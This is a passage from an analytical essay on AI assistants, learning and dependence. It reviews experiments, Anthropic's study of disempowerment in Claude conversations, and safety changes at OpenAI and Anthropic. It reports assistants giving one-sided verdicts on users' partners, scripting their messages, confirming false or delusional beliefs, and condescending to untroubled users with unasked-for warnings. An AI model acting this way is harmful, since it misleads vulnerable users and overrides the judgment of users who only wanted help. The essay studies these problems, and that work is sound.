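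Each row has only two to seven people, so one unusual programmer could change an average a good deal. This table also shares a weakness with Liu's, because people chose their own way of working. The overall difference between the two groups rests on random assignment, but Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next two years might have asked better questions.

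Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies bear more directly on dependence. On one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a more explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied largely on asking people not to use other tools, so some of the people they counted as working unaided may have had help.

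### A trial in which students learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of what the other teams found. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a test without help and came back about a week later for a second test and a second essay, also without help.

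Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3% on the immediate test. A week later they were still 3.9 points above the control average of 50.0%, and graders rated their unaided essays about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. None of the other experiments here tested people without AI after a delay of known length, so this result deserves as much attention as the more alarming ones.

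The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. In Liu's experiment, participants practised by working out the answer, so once GPT-5 supplied an answer such as 17/20, they had nothing left to practise. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students most often used AI to explain concepts. A student who asks ChatGPT how gene editing works still has to understand the reply and use it in an essay. Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also tied the students' pay to their performance and told them at the start that tests would follow.

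The 9% of AI users who mostly had ChatGPT do the work handed in better essays than the control group on the first day, but the advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is again only suggestive, because these users chose to work that way and there were about half a dozen of them.

How much a person already knows may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. An experienced lawyer can tell what is good about a draft and learn from it, but a beginner may not be able to.

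### Homework that nobody supervises

Trials like these last an hour or a few practice sessions. To study a longer period, Sina Rismanchian and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill analysed millions of student interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, from before ChatGPT's release to late 2025. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one.

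The time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31%, and the time college students spent fell by 27%, while time on graphing problems hardly changed. College applicants answered more word problems correctly when they practised unsupervised, but their success rate on word problems in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their graphing did not get worse, which makes general explanations such as pandemic school closures less likely.

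The researchers could not observe whether students were using a chatbot, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But the large drop developed over nearly three years of ordinary study, which partly answers the complaint that the experiments were short and artificial. Like most of the experiments, the study concerns skills that students never properly acquired. Research on doctors provides some evidence about losing skills one already has. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, specialists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of procedures before their clinics adopted AI and 22% afterwards. That study was also observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

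### Study modes

AI companies have responded by adding teaching modes to their chatbots. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It first asks what the student already knows and wants to learn, then guides them with questions and hints. According to Education Week (2025), it is designed to keep guiding students even if they demand the answer. Claude's Learning Mode also replies with guiding questions (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*). Gemini's Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and checks the student's understanding along the way.

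When they launched, these modes were the ordinary models with extra written instructions, which models do not always follow. *TeachLM* (2025), a project to train tutoring models on real learning data, includes an informal test of all three across dozens of conversations. The testers found that the modes sometimes gave away answers, responded badly to confusion, and tended to ask multiple-choice questions rather than open ones. The companies have since released newer models, so the details may be out of date.

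Hints count as scaffolding only if they taper off. In *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026), a university teacher argues that a tutor should answer the same question differently in week ten than in week two. The teacher's course tutor follows the teaching calendar and holds back material the class has not reached.

Two companies have published trials of their study modes. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams, using either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, OpenAI could not distinguish their results from the control group's, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The company was still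 analysing the data when it published these results, and says it remains to be seen whether the gains last.

The trial in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) was larger and longer. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning in two mathematics lessons a week for eight weeks. Those classes ended 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Given the margin of error, the lead could be anywhere from almost nothing (0.027) to nearly half a standard deviation (0.488). Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so the lessons may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

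Google and Fab AI stress that teachers were essential to this result. The teachers set the goals, wrote the opening questions, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The same teachers taught the classes with and without Gemini, according to the trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026). The difference is therefore unlikely to come from better teachers, though the teachers may have put more work into the lessons with tablets.

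Both trials suggest that a study mode can be better than no AI, but neither company compared its study mode with its ordinary chatbot, which most students would otherwise use. Bastani's experiment is still the best evidence that hints protect learning better than a plain chatbot does, but it used a custom version of the chatbot that pupils could not buy.

### Who would leave it switched on?

A student using ChatGPT's study mode can switch it off and get the answer immediately. OpenAI told Education Week at launch that there were no guardrails against this, and nobody seems to have published data on how often students do it.

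The available figures suggest that this could happen often. In Liu's second experiment, where people could use GPT-5 as they liked, 61% mainly asked for answers. In the Sierra Leone classrooms, only 5% of conversations focused on getting answers, but a teacher was present and had planned the lesson. Google and Fab AI note that often only about 5% of people use a new educational tool when it is optional. Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the non-profit Khan Academy, had 700,000 users in American schools in the 2024–25 school year, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). By April 2026, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, was saying that Khanmigo had been a non-event for many students.

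A company could remove the option to turn tutoring off. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train tutoring directly into its main models once it had learned what works. If ordinary ChatGPT then responded to requests with questions, it would keep some students from relying on it for answers. It would also annoy the many people who only wanted to know what 3/5 + 1/4 is and had not asked for tutoring. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes or limits on use will help more than a little, because people will still be tempted to let a tool that can do nearly everything do their work.

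### Skills that may not be worth keeping

One could accept all the results so far and still question whether they matter. Few people can now extract a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. If an adult will always have a phone, being slower at fractions without it does him little harm, and he may spend the time he saves on something he values more. On this view, an experiment that takes the assistant away tests people in a situation that rarely occurs.

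This is a good argument for some skills, and the researchers partly accept it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can fix a syntax mistake with a quick search, and remembering syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. Rismanchian made a similar distinction in his own work. He stopped using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers when he noticed that he could no longer write, but he still uses it to code.

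The argument is weaker for the skills people need for checking the assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because someone has to notice when the assistant's code is wrong. Better models reduce that need but don't remove it. An assistant that fails one time in a thousand can still do serious damage if nobody recognises the failure, and people get little practice at spotting such rare errors.

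Dependence on AI help is more worrying for skills that other skills build on. Liu and colleagues justify their choice of fractions this way, since a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. This is a strong reason to worry about the Turkish pupils, but a weaker one to worry about Liu's participants, who were adults on a research platform and may never need algebra again.

People also cannot hand everything over to an assistant, however good it becomes. Hannah can have it write every message to her sister, but she will have to speak for herself when they meet at their father's bedside. Nobody has yet run an experiment like Liu's on quarrels or grief, so it is only a guess that help with these weakens people's ability to handle them alone, as help with fractions seems to.

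Persistence would be the most serious loss, because people need it to learn almost anything. If ten minutes with an assistant made Daniel quicker to give up in general, that would harm him even though he no longer needs fractions. But Liu and colleagues only gave him more fractions. To test whether the effect is general, they would have to give him an unrelated task, such as a puzzle or a difficult letter, and see how long he kept at it.

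## Verdicts and ready-made messages in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In the experiments with fractions and code, researchers took the assistant away to see what people could do alone. In ordinary life people rarely lose access to it, and they can keep asking what to think of a husband or what to text a sister. Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for harm in such requests in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and one co-author worked at Anthropic, and the other two at the University of Toronto. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper among its 2026 posters.

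Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions conflict with her values. This differs from dependence. A single letter could disempower Hannah even if she could have written a better one herself. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the facts, know what matters to her or act on it.

They distinguish three kinds of disempowerment potential, which Hannah's quarrel with her sister can illustrate.

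| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or supplies a doubtful claim of fact | Hannah asks why her sister hasn't replied, and Claude answers that she is certainly jealous |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves it to Claude to decide what is right or who is a good person | Hannah asks if she is wrong to be angry, and Claude answers that her sister is selfish and that she owes her nothing |
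| Action distortion | The user hands over a decision or an act that depends on her values | Claude writes a message breaking off contact, and Hannah sends it as it stands |

A transcript rarely shows whether the sister really is jealous, or what Hannah cares about most, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness, which creates a potential for harm even if he never abuses that power.

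### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models do the reading.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual, along with those in which the user meant harm. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three were the kinds of potential in the table. The other four were conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance or dependency, and treating Claude as an authority. Opus also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message.
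3. Opus wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done in each conversation of interest.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The summaries contain sample phrases, but these are illustrative and not exact quotations. The researchers read the summaries and not the conversations.

This procedure used a tool called Clio. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions run their own studies with it in a pilot. Outsiders can't check the December conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study.

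One person checked the ratings by hand, using 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic when giving feedback. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74% of 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers had also added extra severe cases to the 50, so the check can't establish how often Opus wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. As with OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment, even a few such errors matter when the real cases are one in several thousand. In a separate test, Haiku made the opposite kind of error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

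### How common each kind was

Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for every level.

| Rated by Opus | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
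| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The researchers' headline finding is that severe potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which is true of each of the three kinds separately. If the kinds never overlapped, their combined rate would be about 1 in 700, but they often occur together.

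Action distortion, which includes writing people's messages for them, is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, where it occurs in 1 in 113 conversations.

The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind according to the paper, or 9.5% according to Anthropic's published chart. The rate was roughly 5 to 6% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations.

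Opus rated 1 in 2,500 conversations, or 400 per million, as showing severe reliance or dependency. To assign this rating, it had to consider what happens to the user when Claude is unavailable, which is close to the definition of dependence used so far. Long conversations and daily use did not count by themselves. In the severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did each day, even about whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, people had no other working support. In most of the rest, they had some support, and Claude filled the gaps.

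In one group of moderate cases, which resembled Omar's repeated questions about the cyclist, users kept asking the same thing after getting consistent answers. Claude frequently told them that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking. Pointing out the pattern is evidently not always enough to break it, although people who stopped at that point would not be in this group.

Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about 3,000 conversations per million. These users described bereavement, abuse, financial ruin or suicidal thoughts, often several at once. Sharma and colleagues think that an assistant should put such people's immediate safety ahead of their independence. Disempowerment potential was higher among users who were more vulnerable, attached or dependent. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so one alarming remark could have raised both ratings.

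### Judging a partner from one side of the story

In one group of severe conversations, users described trouble with a partner and asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether the partner loved them and what to do. Claude called partners "toxic", "abusive", "narcissistic" or "cowardly", and told some users to leave or to block the other person. These conversations ran from about 15 exchanges to more than 200. These users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely disputed it.

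Other groups were about parents, colleagues and neighbours. Claude divided the blame for a dispute into percentages for some users. It told people having affairs that their spouse was "emotionally dead" and that the affair was a way of choosing authenticity.

Claude had only one side's account in all these cases. If Hannah describes the quarrel, she will probably remember her sister's worst remark better than her own. A friend who knows them both might point out that Hannah was sharp at Christmas. Claude can't, so when it calls the sister toxic, it adds no information to Hannah's account, though she may take it for a second opinion.

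Such verdicts can also affect what people do next. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship.

Still, some partners are abusive, and a person who has heard for years that she is imagining things may need a plain answer. Opus couldn't identify these cases because it read the same one-sided account that Claude had, so some of the conversations it rated as severe may have contained good advice. That doesn't excuse Claude's certainty, because it could tell a user that what she describes would be abuse, and that she can get help, without diagnosing a man it knows only from her messages.

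The boundary between the kinds is also uncertain here. The rating instructions treat "narcissist" as a claim of fact and "selfish" as a moral judgment, though most people mean much the same thing by either word in a quarrel. If a user calls her husband selfish and Claude merely agrees, that doesn't count as value judgment distortion under the instructions, since the judgment was already hers.

### Messages scripted down to the hour

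The most common form of action distortion was "complete scripting". In one severe group, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were romantically interested in. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, told them to wait three or four hours or to send the message at 18:00, estimated their chances, and planned physical advances step by step. The users sent the text with few or no changes and returned for the next message, often 50 to 100 times in a conversation.

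Because these summaries are vivid, readers can easily overestimate how many people they describe. The researchers sorted 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential into 235 groups, an average of about 56 per group. While developing the method, they also noticed that summaries did not always match the conversations.

Some users later told Claude that they regretted messages they had sent. One summary covers about 50 cases in which people had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Their remarks included "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Several had been blocked or rejected, or had made the conflict worse.

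Opus found signs of regretted action in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 2% of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. The true share could well be higher, because someone who regrets a message a week later is unlikely to return to the conversation to mention it. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group of such messages.

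The 0.018% also covers more than messages. The instructions include regret about using Claude at all, and give the example of a user who keeps coming back although she knows she shouldn't. A separate figure for this kind of dependence, where people find it hard to stop, would be useful, but Sharma and colleagues did not publish one.

False beliefs that users acted on were more common, at 0.048% of conversations. Some users came to believe that relatives or the police were conspiring against them, and ended relationships or sent accusing messages as a result. Most expressed no regret, because they still held these beliefs.

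### Why users approved

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues had the same models rate 563,612 such conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given a thumbs-up to about 80% of them. For each of the three kinds of potential, that share was higher among conversations rated moderate or severe. This was true across subjects, so it can't be explained simply by people complaining more about faulty code than about advice on love.

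How Opus rated the conversations may explain part of this result. Under the instructions, a conversation generally gets a lower rating if the user objects to or questions the answer, and a higher one if the user accepts everything. Users who accept everything are presumably also quicker to click the thumbs-up. But the result would still matter to a developer even if this explained all of it, because training on those clicks would reward the conversations that Opus had marked as risky.

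Users who regretted something they had done approved less often than average, as expected, since Opus identified these cases by their regret. Users who had come to hold false beliefs are a greater worry because they approved more often than average, so Anthropic could not tell from their ratings that anything had gone wrong.

Companies don't train directly on every click, so the researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each, and Opus marked which of them supported disempowerment, for instance by deciding a moral question outright instead of directing the user back to her own values. The researchers then used the preference model to select the top-rated reply from increasingly large sets, and checked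 whether the share of disempowering selections rose or fell as the sets grew.

Suppose half of all replies to a message are disempowering. A preference model that avoided them whenever possible would pick one only if every reply on offer was disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) with four replies. A model that ignored whether replies were disempowering would pick a disempowering reply half the time, however many it could choose from. Anthropic's model was much closer to the second, picking disempowering replies roughly as often as chance would. Training on its scores would therefore not have made Claude noticeably more disempowering in these conversations, but it would not have corrected the problem either.

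Sharma and colleagues mainly blame the short-term focus of ratings, but they also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. Patients leave decisions to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which the other person decides. If Hannah would still want Claude to make such decisions after thinking it over, an assistant that kept handing them back to protect her values would be overriding those values.

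The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers examined one conversation at a time and never spoke to the users. They suggest interviews and studies that follow people across many conversations. A follow-up study could show people their old scripts a month later and ask whether they were glad they had them.

### More flagged conversations in 2025

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before. But the rise continued gradually over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump.

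Part of the rise came from people talking to Claude more often about health, relationships and other personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. That may be because users became more willing to confide in Claude, or because more vulnerable people started rating their conversations.

The researchers also suggest that as models improve, people have fewer plain failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. The overall approval rate rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, which fits this idea. None of these explanations has been tested against the others, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one of them.

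### One request under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Developers also train their models on written principles, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that bear on reliance. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Reliance is treated differently if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and encourage them to have other good sources of support. Anthropic also warns against paternalism.

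OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, addresses reliance mainly through the user's ties to other people. Under a section OpenAI added in October 2025, the assistant should support those ties and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Other parts tell the assistant to respect users' choices about their own lives and not to flatter them.

Suppose Hannah types, "Write the exact text I should send my sister, and tell me what time to send it." Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether she would endorse this reliance on reflection. If she knows what she wants to say and is just tired, she probably would, and Claude should write the text. But a message to her sister differs from code, because her sister will read it as evidence of how Hannah feels. The users who protested that "it wasn't me" realized only after sending their messages that they didn't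 endorse their reliance, whereas Claude has to guess in advance whether Hannah would.

Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT would have little reason not to write the text, since it is an attempt to reach a relative. It could also mention that a phone call might work better. Neither assistant has any basis for suggesting an hour unless Hannah has told it when her sister is usually free, and both companies require their models to be honest about what they don't know.

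The two sets of rules lead to different results if this is Hannah's thirtieth script. By then Claude would have good reason to think the habit isn't good for her, and under the constitution it should probably suggest that she try writing a draft herself. The Model Spec's section on real-world ties would hardly apply if she was seeing her sister every week, even if she could no longer text her without help.

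The instructions Sharma and colleagues gave Opus are stricter than either company's rules. A personal message that Claude writes with little input from the user can count as moderate action distortion potential even the first time. So Claude could follow its constitution, give Hannah the help she requested, and still add to the 9,000 conversations per million. To avoid this rating, it would have to ask her questions first or direct her back to her own values, neither of which she requested.

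An easier way to avoid it would be to write the text and add a line telling Hannah that she knows best. When the researchers reviewed the preference-model test, they found that Opus had sometimes passed one reply and marked down another with the same advice because only the first included such a line. But Hannah would probably skip the line and copy the text.

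## ChatGPT and Claude comfort and diagnose users who had not asked

The people who had Claude script their messages mostly got what they asked for. Around the same time, other users of Claude and ChatGPT complained that when they asked for information or comments on a piece of work, the assistant told them to calm down or hinted that they might be ill. OpenAI and Anthropic had each changed their products to protect people in serious trouble, and each later revised those changes.

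### OpenAI's safety changes after the lawsuits

In April 2025 a 16-year-old boy in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Morrin (2026) reports in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. His parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. In November, two American legal organisations filed seven more suits over suicides and delusions that they blame on ChatGPT.

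Morrin also describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after months of using ChatGPT, which had appeared several times to confirm his belief that she had poisoned him. In such cases, ChatGPT is accused of going along with someone when it should have objected.

In late August OpenAI named four areas in which it would improve its help for people in crisis, and on 2 September it gave more detail in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company promised to pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before it answers. OpenAI's tests had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A router, software that picks a model to fit the conversation, would make the switch whatever model the user had selected.

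Testing began later that month, and people who had chosen GPT-4o soon noticed replies that didn't sound like it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router worked one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask weren't told about the switch. The router also seemed to cover more than OpenAI had suggested. The September announcement gave acute distress as its example, but Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which would include many of the conversations people have with a chatbot they like.

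Subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o only weeks earlier. Now a subscriber who mentioned her late mother might get one reply from a more cautious model and the next from GPT-4o again. OpenAI has not published evidence that people fared better when it rerouted their messages.

In October, after work with clinicians, the company also changed its default model. It estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65 to 80% less common in real traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, an automated grader rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement on such conversations, with 39% fewer undesired answers, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version.

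These figures come from conversations in which the user seemed to be in trouble. A model that comforted every user could score very well. OpenAI did not publish a comparable figure for how often the new model comforted users who were fine.

### GPT-5.2 and "take a breath"

OpenAI published an example of ChatGPT's new manner, a reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT gently tells him that nothing can do this, has him name five things he can see, asks him to breathe slowly, and suggests that he talk to a friend or a doctor. This seems reasonable for someone so frightened.

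After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its users began to complain of similar treatment when they asked ordinary questions. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* lists "take a breath" and "stop spiraling" among the phrases that annoyed them. People on Reddit said they felt "infantilized" because the chatbot assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

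Suppose Hannah asks what will happen to her father's house if he moves into a care home, and the chatbot begins by telling her to breathe and assuring her that she isn't failing him. That opening doesn't answer her question, and it raises the possibility that she is failing him, which she hadn't mentioned and may not have thought of.

OpenAI has not said that its October changes caused this tone. The timing and the similar phrases make a connection plausible, but companies change many things between models, and another change could also be the cause. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how common the problem was, since people who didn't mind the tone had little reason to post about it.

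On 3 March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of the next model, that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overbearing, "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." and illustrated the change with both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco".

GPT-5.2 begins by telling the user "you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then lists features of the city, such as long working hours, people who expect to move away, and too many choices on dating apps. Near the end it says none of this makes the user unlovable and offers to "diagnose this properly" if the user supplies an age range and some history.

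GPT-5.3's answer opens with the remark that a lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because anything is wrong with them. OpenAI praises the answer for going straight to the point without the old answer's "unhelpful" opening. The new opening is an improvement because a remark about people in general doesn't attribute a fear to the user. But the new answer contains at least as much reassurance as the old one, including statements that the user might not be the problem, that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and that the cause is "not a personal failure".

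The new answer also makes more guesses about the user. It infers from how they talk about relationships that they want depth and emotional connection, and it mentions their upcoming move to New York, which ChatGPT had presumably learned about from earlier conversations. Some users will like being known this well. But OpenAI chose this example to show that the model assumes less, and it mainly shows that the model has stopped using an irritating phrase.

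OpenAI reported that, in its tests, GPT-5.3 made up to 26.8% fewer factual errors than earlier models. The company gave no figure for unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings, so outsiders can't tell how much less often the model makes them.

### Claude's reminder in long conversations

Anthropic told Claude more explicitly to look for illness. The instruction appears in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), published on 5 August 2025. This is the system prompt, a set of instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. Claude was to watch for signs that someone might unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality", even in conversations that began harmlessly. If it noticed such signs, it was to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and to share its concerns openly.

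Instructions at the start of a conversation can have less effect as the conversation gets longer. Claude rereads the whole conversation before each reply, and after a hundred messages the system prompt is a small part of the text, far from the newest message. From August 2025, Anthropic therefore added a reminder to long conversations, placing it at the end of the user's newest message, where Claude would read it immediately before answering.

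The reminder that users copied out had eight paragraphs. One repeated the passage on mania and psychosis almost word for word. Others told Claude not to open with praise, to avoid emojis, to examine theories critically, and to keep track of whether it was in a role-play. Nearly all of this was already in the system prompt, so Anthropic was mostly repeating its rules.

But repeating a reminder can change how a model behaves. The length of the conversation triggered this one, not anything the person had said, so a novelist revising her ninth chapter got the same reminder as a man who had become convinced he was a prophet. A model that has just read a list of psychiatric symptoms next to the newest message is probably more likely to identify those symptoms in the message.

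Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* gives the fullest account of the complaints. Users could read the reminder in a log of Claude's reasoning, and they describe a friendly, interested assistant turning cold and suspicious. One user said that every long conversation had "turned into a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". Fitzgerald compares the effect to a restaurant manager announcing over the intercom that the customer at table seven has stayed too long and needs watching.

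His article is a polemic, and he doesn't name the users or say how many there were. He also overstates the instructions. Anthropic told Claude to raise a concern if it noticed signs of illness, not to treat every long conversation as a symptom. Still, the reports are believable, because Anthropic also told Claude to be less warm and more critical at a point when the user had done nothing to warrant either.

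Fitzgerald wants such mechanisms to be invisible. ChatGPT's router was close to invisible, and people objected to that too. If the reminder had been hidden, users would not have seen the words "mania" and "psychosis", but they would still have received the colder replies, with no way to find out why. Those who saw the reminder at least knew that nothing they had written had caused the change in Claude.

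Another set of instructions drew similar protests in October 2025, when Anthropic gave Claude a memory of past conversations. According to copies that users circulated, Claude was to take special care not to let people become attached to or dependent on it, and possible signs of dependency included ordinary remarks such as "talking to you helps". The instructions could therefore lead Claude to distance itself from users who were only thanking it.

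### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic had rewritten the passage by autumn 2026. The table compares the August 2025 prompt with Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains versions from 30 October and 9 November.

| Subject | August 2025 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | Explicitly and openly, without sugar-coating it or being infantilising | Openly |
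| Feelings | Not covered in this passage | Claude can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs |
| Disagreement | Not covered | Reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality |
| Diagnosis | Not covered | Claude cannot diagnose anyone with a mental health condition |
| Earlier parts of the conversation | Not covered | Claude avoids going back over them and brings up its concern kindly |

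Without the rule about disagreement, Claude could count a user's denial that she is unwell as further evidence that she is. The advice against going back over the conversation would help with the "meta discussions" that Fitzgerald's user complained about, although Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason.

The reminder still exists, but Anthropic now tells Claude that the reminder is meant to help it remember its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic also tells Claude to follow the reminder when it is relevant and to carry on as normal otherwise, which might have prevented much of the trouble in 2025.

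Other changes give Claude more reason to intervene. When a person is in crisis "or expressing distress", Claude is now to put their wellbeing ahead of the task they set. Distress is a low threshold, so if Hannah mentions that she cried while writing to her sister, Claude could take that as a reason to discuss the crying and leave the letter for later. Under both the old and new prompts, Claude should also try, in ambiguous cases, to ensure that the person is happy and going about things in a healthy way.

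In 2026 people also reported that Claude was telling them to go to sleep. The November prompt contains no instruction about sleep, but it does contain one to care for a person's "mental and physical wellbeing" throughout the conversation. Claude could be applying that general instruction, or it could have acquired the habit in training.

Such advice can be reasonable. Morrin counts disrupted sleep among the harms that can develop even when nothing in a conversation looks unsafe, and a friend who was still up at three in the morning might give the same advice. But the friend would know whether Hannah works nights, which Claude usually doesn't. The advice is also useless to someone with a deadline at nine, even if it is medically correct.

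### Danger that builds over many messages

Morrin makes the best argument for speaking up without being asked. In the cases that worry clinicians, people drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and no single message marks the turning point. An assistant that waits to be asked for help may wait too long, because people who are losing touch with reality seldom ask whether they are.

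Even the safety tests that cover more than a single reply mostly stop after about five exchanges, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several messages than over one, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. This decline gave Anthropic a good reason to repeat its rules to Claude late in a conversation, whether or not the text it used was good.

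Some warning signs are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI has developed what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries might help ChatGPT recognise that a calm question follows an alarming one from last week, but they could also carry a mistaken impression from one conversation into the next.

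Morrin's article is a viewpoint that reports no new experiment. It gives a strong reason for caution, that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write nearly the same words while one is settled and the other is close to breakdown. Patients who say the least are sometimes at the highest risk, and some whose thoughts seem wildly disordered are no danger to anyone. Morrin also warns that interventions can seem intrusive or rigid and drive people away.

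### What Anthropic's tests measured

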